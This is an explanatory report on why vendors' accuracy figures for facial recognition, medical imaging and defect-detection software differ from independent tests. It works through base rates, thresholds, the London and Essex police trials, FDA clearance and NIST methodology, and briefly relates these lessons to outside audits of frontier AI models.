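# Vendor accuracy claims and independent audits in facial recognition, medical imaging and defect detection

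## What an accuracy figure measures

Facial recognition software compares faces in photographs or video with a stored set of portraits. Medical image analysis software marks signs of disease in X-rays and other scans, and defect-detection systems inspect goods on a production line for faults. Vendors advertise accuracy figures for these systems. Government laboratories, hospitals, academics and regulators sometimes test the same products and get different figures. The size of these differences and the reasons for them are also relevant to the newer question of how much outsiders should rely on the safety evaluations that developers publish of their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

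A vendor claim is a performance figure that the company making or selling a system publishes or gives to buyers. An independent evaluation is a test that a body outside the developer's control designs, runs and reports, regardless of who pays for it. An audit is an independent evaluation meant to check a specific claim or requirement.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Most of these systems decide whether something is present, such as a tumour, a crack or a wanted person, and raise an alert if it is. They can fail by missing a real case or by raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases for which it raises no alert. To calculate either, testers need a reference standard, which is a source of correct answers such as a biopsy or an expert panel.

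A radiologist or a police officer who receives an alert does not yet know the truth, and needs a different figure. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. (Machine-learning papers often use the word "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.) It depends on the system and also on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything the system examines:

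Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

*The Challenge Dataset*, a 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, examined a commercial product that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.93. At the researchers' hospital group in Ontario, about half of all chest X-rays are abnormal. If the developer's figures held there, the product would flag 480 of the 500 abnormal images in every 1,000, along with 35 of the 500 normal ones, and 93% of its alerts would be correct. In a screening programme where only 10 images in 1,000 are abnormal, the same product, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag nine or ten of the abnormal images and about 69 normal ones, so only 12% of its alerts would be correct.

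Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide in such a setting. Software that never raised an alert would be correct for 990 of the 1,000 people screened, so it would have 99% accuracy and zero sensitivity.

### Thresholds, watchlists and the ROC curve

A live facial recognition system searches each passing face against a watchlist, a set of portraits of people the police are looking for. For faces of people on the watchlist, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches that return the right person. For faces of people not on it, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches that return a match. TPIR is a form of sensitivity, and FPIR corresponds to 1 minus specificity. Some testers instead report the false negative identification rate, which is 1 minus TPIR if they count misses in the same way.

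Systems that check a face against one claimed identity, as at a passport gate, have two error rates of their own. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it rejects.

All these rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows this trade-off for one product. The laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, replayed street video in which 401 recruited subjects walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total.

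| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, watchlist of 180,000 | Expected FPIR, watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removed 46 of the 48 false alerts but lowered TPIR by about seven percentage points. A seller could quote "finds 94% of people on the list" from the top row and "one false alert in 20,000" from the fourth. Both would be true results of the same test, but no single setting of the product achieves both.

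The size of the watchlist also matters, since every extra portrait adds a chance of a false match. As long as false alerts are rare, FPIR grows roughly in proportion to the size of the list. The laboratory used this relationship to scale its results down from 180,000 portraits. At threshold 55, a list of 1,800 would give a rate of about 1 in 57,000. An FPIR is incomplete without a threshold and a watchlist size, and two such figures are comparable only when the lists are similar in size.

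Medical papers often avoid choosing a threshold by using the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the plot as one number, the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is useful for comparing products before a threshold has been chosen. However, a hospital runs a product at one threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how many misses and false alarms occur there.

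### Comparing errors instead of accuracies

When accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%, errors rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that some 38,000 people walked past the police cameras in Oxford Street on 16 July 2022. An error rate of 0.1% would have produced about 38 false alerts that day, and 1% about 380.

The same effect can hide an improvement. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports NPL's tests of NeoFace, the NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using. Earlier versions had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 0.1%, and the version tested had about 0.017% at its default threshold with a watchlist of 10,000. Few buyers would notice the resulting rise in specificity from 99.9% to 99.98%, but it means that false alerts fell from one per 1,000 passers-by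 to one per 6,000. The real gain was probably larger, because the earlier figure came from watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 portraits. Misses fell less steeply, from about 28% to 11%.

Very low error rates are usually based on only a few events. In the Corsight test, the FPIR of 0.17% at threshold 55 came from seven false alerts involving just three people, and the standard error was 0.13 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate. At threshold 63 there were no false alerts. But even if each of the 4,000 walks counted as an independent trial, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,300 for that very large watchlist.

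Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many abnormal images a hospital needs to check a product's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 0.95, the hospital needs about 68 images for a good chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 0.85, and about 203 to show that it exceeds 0.90.

### The London trials of 2016 to 2019

The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices most of London, carried out ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the University of Essex watched the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, from the control room and on the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) presents the results. Two error rates for these six trials then circulated, about 0.1% from the Met and 81% from press coverage of the Essex work.

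The system produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier match of the same person, which left 42. Officers in the control room compared the two images behind each alert and rejected 16 as not credible. Their colleagues went after the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and asked them for identification, which showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

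From these counts anyone can compute several honest percentages:

| What the figure compares | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed correct, out of all alerts analysed | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Alerts not confirmed correct, out of all alerts analysed | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| Alerts rejected in the control room, out of all alerts analysed | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Stops of the wrong person, out of all completed stops | 14 of 22 | 64% |
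| Alerts proved wrong, out of all alerts analysed | 14 of 42 | 33% |

The 81% is the figure that Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, and other journalists reported. The Met replied that it was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" of the Essex findings. Its own figure used another denominator. As the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff explained to Verdict, the force divided incorrect matches by everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The two results are compatible. If all 34 unconfirmed alerts were false, an error rate of 0.1% would correspond to about 34,000 scanned faces, a plausible number for six days on busy streets. (There is some doubt about which trials the 0.1% covers: Thompson applied it to all six, while Mansfield gave the same rate for the earlier software as an average over four deployments.)

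The appropriate denominator depends on who is using the figure. A commuter who wants to know the chance of a wrong alert on the way to work needs the rate per face. An officer deciding whether to stop someone and the person being stopped both need the rate per alert.

The 81% also includes matches that were never proved wrong. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom the control room dismissed or of the four who disappeared. The share of wrong alerts could be anywhere from 33%, if all 20 were on the watchlist, to 81%, if none were. It is probably towards the upper end, because officers could rule out some matches on obvious grounds such as age or sex. But their judgement was not reliable, as they were wrong about 14 of the 22 matches they believed and managed to check. Because of this uncertainty, Fussey and Murray avoided the terms "true positive" and "false positive" and counted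 only verified correct and verified incorrect matches.

In a table of the Met's deployments, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counts every unconfirmed alert as an error, listing eight true and 38 false positives for the same six trials.

Both headline figures leave out the people the system misses. Police cannot count the wanted people who walk past unnoticed, so to measure TPIR they have to put people on a watchlist and send them past the cameras. The Met kept a separate "blue" watchlist of police officers and technical staff to monitor the system. For the earlier NeoFace software, Mansfield gave a TPIR of about 72%, so it missed more than one in four of the watchlisted people who passed the cameras.

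Much of the gap between a low false alert rate per face and a high one per alert comes from the base rate, the share of people scanned who are on the watchlist. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, Big Brother Watch counted 8,600 faces scanned, seven false alerts and one genuine alert. The false alert rate was 0.08% per face, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong. If 100 people on the watchlist had walked past and the system had recognised 72 of them, the same seven false alerts would have been only 9% of all alerts.

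National police guidance in Britain suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000. On these numbers, the Oxford Circus deployment met that limit, so a force can follow the guidance even when most of its alerts are wrong.

Both rates can also be low at once. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported 383,356 match attempts by that force, which produced 61 alerts, one of them wrong. The error rate was therefore 0.0003% of attempts and 1.6% of alerts. A very low rate per face does not prove that a system is useful. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that police in a later trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and recorded a single false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology. Essex Police's public guidance, *Live Facial Recognition*, now advises that no single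 figure can describe accuracy and gives TPIR and FPIR together.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

When an outside figure is worse than a vendor's, the meaning of the gap depends on what the outsiders did.

Outsiders can repeat a vendor's test by running the same version of the product on the same data at the same settings. A clearly different result suggests a mistake in the original test or a misleading report of it. This is the only comparison that directly checks whether the vendor described its own test truthfully. The settings have to match closely. When Mansfield reran the same street video at the same match threshold but with looser rules for detecting a face, TPIR rose from 85% to 89% and false alerts also rose.

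**Testing on new data.** Testing a medical system on patients from institutions or periods that played no part in building it is usually called external validation. The developer's own figure often comes from internal validation, in which the training and test images share a source and therefore its peculiarities. Sanayei and colleagues tested the commercial X-ray product and three models trained on public data on 410 images from their own hospitals. They found a gap of 20.7% in sensitivity and 10.5% in specificity against the developer-reported values. They also cite a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell 30 points on a second set of X-rays. Such gaps do not show that a vendor lied, because the product may have performed exactly as advertised on the developer's images and the buyer may have been wrong to expect the same performance elsewhere.

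A field trial tests a system where people will use it and under real conditions, while a laboratory test uses stored images or video. NPL's face recognition tests fall somewhere in between. The video came from real police deployments, with real crowds and summer sunshine. But NPL replayed it afterwards, the recruited subjects had been told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and their watchlist portraits were good-quality photographs taken the same day. Under those conditions, the Corsight software found 89% of the subjects at threshold 55.

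Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a University of Cambridge trial of the system that Essex Police was using. In the trial, 188 actors walked past live police cameras in Chelmsford, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. The streets, subjects and portraits also differed, so the drop from 89% cannot be attributed to field conditions alone.

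The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that vendors submit voluntarily, using large collections of stored photographs. The US Department of Homeland Security tests whole systems, including cameras, with volunteers in a purpose-built facility. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises both programmes. It reports that in the department's 2022 round about 97% of errors came from the camera stage and 3% from the matching algorithm, so a test of the algorithm alone would have missed nearly all of them.

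In Britain, NPL does comparable work for police forces. Hospital researchers test medical products on their own patients, usually one product or a few at a time. Regulators decide whether a medical product may go on sale, but Sanayei and colleagues warn hospitals not to treat approval as a guarantee that a product will work locally. Approval generally reflects performance under ideal conditions, they note, and some jurisdictions exempt certain kinds of predictive software. Field results are the hardest to obtain. When the Bipartisan Policy Center reviewed face recognition testing in 2023, it found no independent body that ran and published operational tests across a range of real settings. Vendors and their customers ran such tests but often kept the results private.

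## Three views on trusting a developer's own figures

People who buy, sell, regulate and study these systems disagree about how much weight a developer's own figures deserve. Sceptics give them little weight until an outsider has checked them. Defenders think serious developers' figures are broadly sound, and blame most gaps on outdated versions, changed conditions and settings that users choose. Other critics care more about whether a test resembles the intended use than about who runs it, so they distrust some independent scores too.

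### Unchecked figures deserve little weight

Sceptics point out that a vendor picks the test data, sets the threshold and decides which results to publish, and that a good figure brings in more sales than a bad one. Buyers who see only the published figure cannot tell how many worse ones exist. Some vendors agree. FaceTec, which sells face verification software, complained in *Standardized Testing for Biometrics* (2018) that "optimistic" in-house results had produced exaggerated marketing and left customers unable to judge a product's security.

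Big Brother Watch's main example is Essex Police. The campaigners used freedom of information law to obtain the force's equality impact assessment, a document in which British public bodies consider whether a policy might discriminate. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that the force had repeated a claim by its supplier, Corsight, that the company's algorithm had a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the lowest of any NIST had tested. The journalists found no such figure in NIST's public data. At least 21 algorithms did better than Corsight's on NIST's own measure of how far false match rates differ between demographic groups.

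NIST also confirmed that the metric Corsight cited applies to checks against one claimed identity, whereas police search a whole watchlist. If software carries out a search as a series of single comparisons, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per comparison becomes about 1 in 1,000 per search with 1,000 portraits. (Some developers' software searches in other ways.)

Corsight called the facts in the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not specify which ones. Essex Police replied that its contract obliged the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. By January 2025 the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing of its own. When it later paused deployments over possible bias, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch (2026) accused it of taking the company's claims "at face value".

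NIST had independently tested a Corsight algorithm, but the company chose what to quote from the evaluation and how to describe it. Similarly, after a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's marketing ranked the company "#1" in several categories. The department said it did not know what this claim referred to, and that its rules required companies to clear such statements with it first.

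In medicine, sceptics mainly object to what the rules allow. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears devices it finds substantially equivalent to existing ones. This pathway does not require a prospective test on patients. "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it," Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Healthcare Dive.

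*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which Dai co-wrote, found that recalls were more likely among devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation. Publicly traded companies also had more recalls, and the researchers suggest that investors' pressure for fast launches may be a reason. They propose that clearances lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, and Dai has suggested a limit of five years. Their evidence is indirect, because a recall does not prove that an advertised accuracy figure was wrong, and a company may have done tests that the public summary leaves out.

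*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to frontier models. It warns against companies "checking their own homework", because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Publishing more does not fully solve this, because public documents rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Competition can make the problem worse, because careless developers can make claims similar to those of careful ones without paying for as much safety work, and customers cannot tell them apart.

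Brundage and his co-authors therefore want outside auditors to see confidential information, and they propose levels of assurance that reflect how much an auditor must take on trust. Some contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess frontier models and could gain from greater demand for audits. Readers who discount vendors' statements because vendors have a stake in them should make some allowance for the contributors' stake too.

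### Serious developers' figures are broadly sound

In December 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Some algorithms had false positive rates that differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and critics cited this as evidence against the technology as a whole. Two trade associations replied in early 2020 that the critics were judging an industry by its weakest products.

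The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) emphasises that NIST had found "undetectable" differences in the most accurate identification algorithms, and that six suppliers had reached this standard for false positives. The International Biometrics + Identity Association conceded that the worst algorithms treated groups very differently, but argued that no government or company would use such poor software, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face-scan report*. NIST (2019) supported part of the industry's reply, stressing in its summary that "different algorithms perform differently" and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

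Defenders conclude that buyers should judge a product by its own latest results. Tony Porter, Corsight's chief privacy officer and a former British surveillance camera commissioner, complained that commentators were still quoting the 2019 study four years later. In *Facial recognition & NIST*, he noted that developers voluntarily submit their algorithms to NIST, which publishes the results. A company that knew its figures were inflated would have little reason to take part. He gave Corsight's accuracy as 99.88% across 12 million images.

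Old results can also make a vendor look better than it is. Computer Weekly found in May 2025 that Corsight had not submitted an algorithm to NIST since mid-2022, although most developers submit one every year or two. Progress on easy photographs had also slowed by then. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a presentation for the developer ROC, Klare (2025) reported that accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors on border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. An outdated version is therefore a weaker explanation for a recent gap on good photographs than for one in 2019.

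Defenders can make a stronger case about settings and inputs, because a vendor doesn't choose the customer's threshold or watchlist photographs. Essex Police told Computer Weekly that more than 50 deployments had produced one false alert, which the force traced to a low-quality portrait on the watchlist. Liberty Investigates reported that, after the pause, the force worked with the supplier to review the results and seek a software update, revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume. Defenders see this as a normal way to find and fix a fault in a sound product. Sceptics reply that the force commissioned its Cambridge trial only after it had begun scanning the public. Big Brother Watch noted that the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by the time of the pause.

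The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, takes a milder position and does not vouch for its members' results. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, because a developer's staff know their own systems best. Outsiders can confirm a developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods, probe a model with their own methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity.

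The Forum also explains why outside results may be unreliable. Few organisations can do the work, and their methods vary in quality. To repeat a test, they may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then the model's answers vary from run to run. Companies may be unwilling to share some of this material because it contains trade secrets or could help an attacker. If an outside result differs from the developer's, the outside test may be the less reliable of the two.

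The Forum acknowledges that repeating tests often uncovers real problems, such as programming errors or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. It disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly over how much control developers should have. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they consider most useful. Brundage and colleagues regard this influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments as part of the problem.

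### A test has to match the use

Independent testing does not help much if it measures the wrong thing. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) criticise NIST and NPL on this ground, though sceptics of vendor claims usually trust both laboratories. They argue that NIST's photographs are too clear, its database too small and the people in test sets too unlike those the police scan. In the NIST set they describe, 14% of the images are from webcams and most of the rest are mugshots. NPL's street test included few teenagers and no children under 12, although police cameras also scan children.

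Their point about database size applies only to some uses. NIST searches up to 12 million faces, while some commercial systems search hundreds of millions from the internet. For British street cameras, the watchlists are far smaller and image quality is the more serious problem. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* likewise warns that accuracy "falls off sharply" outside favourable conditions, and that any measurement needs a description of how the photographs were taken.

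Vendors make the same argument. Oosto's *5 Limitations of NIST’s FRVT Testing for Face Recognition Video Surveillance* accepts NIST's main test as a guide for border control, where people face the camera, but calls it "wholly inadequate" for most video surveillance. The company objects that the test uses still photographs, omits the worst lighting and angles, does not look for individuals in crowds, ignores camera quality and assumes a camera at face level.

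Oosto sells video surveillance software, and on the same page it says its own algorithms "perform exceptionally well" in adverse conditions, without giving a figure. NIST had already run a separate test, described in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, on video of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, including scenes from a sports arena. Oosto's criticism of the main test is still valid, but buyers had more independent evidence than its page suggests.

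FaceTec objected to NIST's planned test of liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph or mask. FaceTec's *NIST FRVT-PAD Commentary* (2022) warned that a test based on previously collected images and video would only "build over-confidence". Attackers had moved on to bypassing the camera and feeding false video into the system. FaceTec urged NIST to invite hackers to attack the products for a reward, as it did with its own $200,000 bounty programme. Four years earlier, FaceTec had welcomed standardised outside testing. It also had a commercial reason to object, since its product needs users to move closer to the camera, so the planned test could not include it.

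Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, distinguish functional performance (how well software does its narrow task) from operational effectiveness (whether using it achieves something worthwhile). They compared police trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. The organisers in Berlin and Nice recruited volunteers, so they could in principle count misses as well as matches. The London and Welsh forces couldn't count misses because they were searching for people who were really wanted. These two forces also had many officers standing by to respond to alerts, which ordinary policing does not allow.

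A 2020 NPL report on the London trials nevertheless concluded that live facial recognition would be an effective policing tool. Yeung and Li call this "methodologically indefensible", because the report had no data on misses and no success criteria fixed in advance. They write that NPL's 2023 evaluation also ignored misses, but that test did measure them, using recruited subjects.

Yeung and Li adapt the four phases of drug trials to the testing of future systems. Developers would test a system first in the laboratory and then on volunteers in the field. A supervised trial in real use would come next, followed by monitoring for as long as the system remained in service. Brundage and colleagues also want monitoring because it can detect changes that a one-off test cannot, and a change to a frontier model can make an audit out of date within days or weeks.

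However, monitoring police cameras cannot count misses either, and it reveals other problems only after the system has affected someone. Dai made this point about medical devices in Optometry Times (2025): "if AI hasn't been tested on people, then people become the test".

### Four questions that divide the views

If outside testers, using similar thresholds, regularly found several times as many errors in current products as the vendors reported, that would support the sceptics. If they found only small differences when testing the latest version at the recommended settings, that would support the defenders. If two independent tests of one product disagreed as widely as vendors and outsiders do, how closely a test matches actual use would seem to matter more than who ran it. In at least one case, NPL's test and the Cambridge trial of Corsight's software used the same threshold but gave very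 different results, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

Different evidence would support each explanation for a gap between a vendor's accuracy figure and an independent result. The sceptics' case would be stronger if outsiders repeated the vendor's test and could not reproduce the published result, or if internal records showed that the company had left out worse ones. The defenders' case would be stronger if the gap disappeared after an update or a corrected setting. If outsiders could reproduce the vendor's figure on the original data but not on the buyer's, the likely cause would be that the test conditions differed from the buyer's. Defenders also accept that changed conditions cause gaps, so the remaining dispute would be about whether the seller should have warned the buyer.

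**Does outside testing correct the figures?** Sceptics expect developers' claims to become more accurate once audits are compulsory, and validated products to fail less often than similar unvalidated ones. The recall study by Lee and colleagues gives this view some support, but devices with and without validation may differ in other ways. Defenders would be right to treat outside tests as a supplement if those tests mostly confirmed what developers had reported. If benchmark scores rose but performance in daily use did not improve, that would support critics such as Canmetin and colleagues.

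**Does the lesson carry over to frontier models?** A face recognition vendor wants a high score, but a frontier developer testing for dangerous capabilities is usually reassured by a low one, and can get it simply by not trying hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The sceptics' case would be stronger if outsiders with good access often found dangerous abilities that developers had missed or left unreported, while the Forum's position would gain support if outsiders with the same access mostly reached the developers' conclusions. If internal and outside tests agreed before release but failed to predict the harm that followed, the priority would be more realistic tests and closer monitoring in use.

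## Facial recognition claims against NIST tests

Face recognition vendors often support their claims with results from NIST, which has tested such software since 2000. Its programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), but older advertisements use the previous name, Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name, so anyone can compare an advertisement with the test it relies on.

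### How the test works

Romine explained in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, NIST's testimony to Congress in February 2020, that any organisation in the world can submit software for testing at any time, free of charge. The developer sends a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers without needing to know how it works. Developers never see the test photographs. NIST (2020) describes the main collections as sequestered, meaning developers cannot use them for training or their own tests. NIST supplies no training data, and the software must not adapt to the images it processes during the test.

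Under these rules, a developer cannot tune its software to the test images, but it can still enter several versions and advertise the best one. By default, NIST's results page for searches lists only the most accurate algorithm from each developer.

The test has two main tracks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares pairs of photographs, and NIST reports the false match and false non-match rates. In one-to-many search, it looks for one person in a gallery, a set of stored portraits. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the error rates for such searches, which testers can measure as follows:

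1. They assemble a gallery. The largest that NIST (2021) describes has one mugshot of each of 12 million people.
2. They search it with photographs of people who are not in it. If even one portrait scores at or above the threshold, the search counts as a false positive. The share of such searches is the FPIR.
3. For each algorithm, they find the threshold that holds FPIR to a fixed level. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page about its 2023 results, gives this level as 0.3%.
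4. They search with new photographs of people who are in the gallery. If the right person does not appear at or above that threshold, the search counts as a miss. The share of misses is the false negative identification rate.

Fixing the FPIR makes the comparison fair, because any developer could reduce its misses by lowering the threshold. Each algorithm needs its own threshold because developers use different scoring scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. NIST warns that none of these scores is a probability that two faces match.

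If the software compares a face with 12 million portraits one at a time, an FPIR of 0.3% requires a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion.

NIST also reports search results for police investigations after a crime. In this mode, the software applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, for a person to examine. Misses are less common because the right face only has to be near the top of the list. But the software returns candidates even when the person is not in the gallery, so its FPIR is 100%. A vendor that quotes a 99.9% success rate from this table therefore gives buyers no information about false alarms.

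### Error rates and difficult photographs

The most accurate algorithms fail in well under 1% of searches on good photographs. In NIST's 2018 test of 127 algorithms, Romine reported, the best ones failed in about a quarter of 1% of mugshot searches. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company Idemia had a success rate of 99.88% on mugshots, or about one miss in 830 searches. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's software missed 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%, or about one search in 670. The later figure is slightly worse, but the galleries and thresholds may have differed, so it does not show that the technology declined.

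Biometric Update wrote that Idemia matched 99.88% "of 12 million faces", but the percentage refers to searches against a gallery of 12 million. Corsight's Tony Porter claimed the same 99.88% for his company's algorithm. But Biometric Update reported that Idemia, CloudWalk, SenseTime, NEC and Paravision filled the top 12 places in the February 2023 results, so Corsight's figure probably came from a different setting, type of photograph or date.

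The most recent claims tend to give ranks and improvements. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's search scenarios, including the one with 12 million mugshots. It also said that its errors in matching visa portraits with border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Klare had also reported progress on border photographs. A 40% reduction could take the error rate from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%, so a border agency would need the rate itself to estimate how many travellers the system would fail to recognise.

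Comparisons over time also require the same test images. NIST closed the programme until September 2025 to install new computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

Patrick Grother (2026), who runs face recognition tests at NIST, said in the June 2026 overview *Face Recognition* that a search will succeed "100% of the time" under certain conditions. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, the person must be in the database, the stored portrait must not be too old, and the image must not have been manipulated. The photograph must also fall within what Grother calls the capture envelope, the range of poses, lighting, sharpness and other conditions that the software can handle.

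To show how wide a range of photographs algorithms can now match, Grother added a 2004 self-portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked the correct portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a full profile taken ten years later. All ten failed to match another photograph, and only one found the match for a third, ranking it 15th. One person's photographs aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate which conditions remain difficult.

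The remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, injuries, children and faces that have aged. Grother reported results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police. The algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million air travellers for people whose stored portraits were taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Some algorithms did much better, and people aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise. A missing-persons unit searching for someone who disappeared at 13 should therefore not expect the accuracy the vendor achieves on recent mugshots.

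### Differences between demographic groups

NIST tested 189 algorithms in its 2019 study, which critics and trade associations interpreted differently. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The largest differences between groups were in the rates of false matches in one-to-one comparisons. Romine told Congress that miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. Most algorithms made more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, and more for women, children and old people. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show a large difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training images may matter.

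NIST's evidence on one-to-many searches was narrower because it came from a single FBI collection of 1.6 million domestic mugshots. Most algorithms had higher false positive rates for African American women, but some had similar rates across the groups compared.

The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. NIST argues that even low rates matter because false matches add up in a search through a large gallery.

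NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The example assumes that an algorithm falsely matches one woman to another once in 100,000 comparisons and one man to another once in 10 million, and never matches women to men. Multiplying each rate by the number of portraits gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 20% for women and 0.8% for men. If police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in this gallery, about 200 of the 208 false positives would come from searches for women, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

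Current algorithms still have large differences in false match rates between demographic groups. NIST's 2025 guide gives results for one Innovatrics algorithm, tested on good frontal portraits at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about 1 in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 in 1 in 72.

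NIST now also measures demographic differences in one-to-many searches, using a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. At one extreme among its examples, an algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. At the other, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The ratio of 200 partly reflects the make-up of the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. Software searching for an East Asian woman therefore has about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. Dividing each group's FPIR by its number of portraits reduces the ratio to about 60. The same correction can also increase a difference. In another example, the FPIR for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women.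 But the gallery has only 10,675 West African women, and after correction the ratio is about 50. (The method assumes that nearly all false matches occur within a group and that the software compares portraits one by one, which some algorithms do not.)

NIST currently says that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make errors unevenly across demographic groups. It acknowledges that some developers have addressed the problem since 2019. It advises users to know which algorithm they are running and to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives, which reduces false positives in that group but increases missed matches for everyone.

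**Image quality.** Canmetin and colleagues criticised NIST for using photographs that were too clear. NIST replied that large differences in false positives appear even with good portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm may score two different people from one group as more similar than two different people from another, possibly because the training images included too few people from the first group. Misses depend much more on photography than false positives do. For example, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle.

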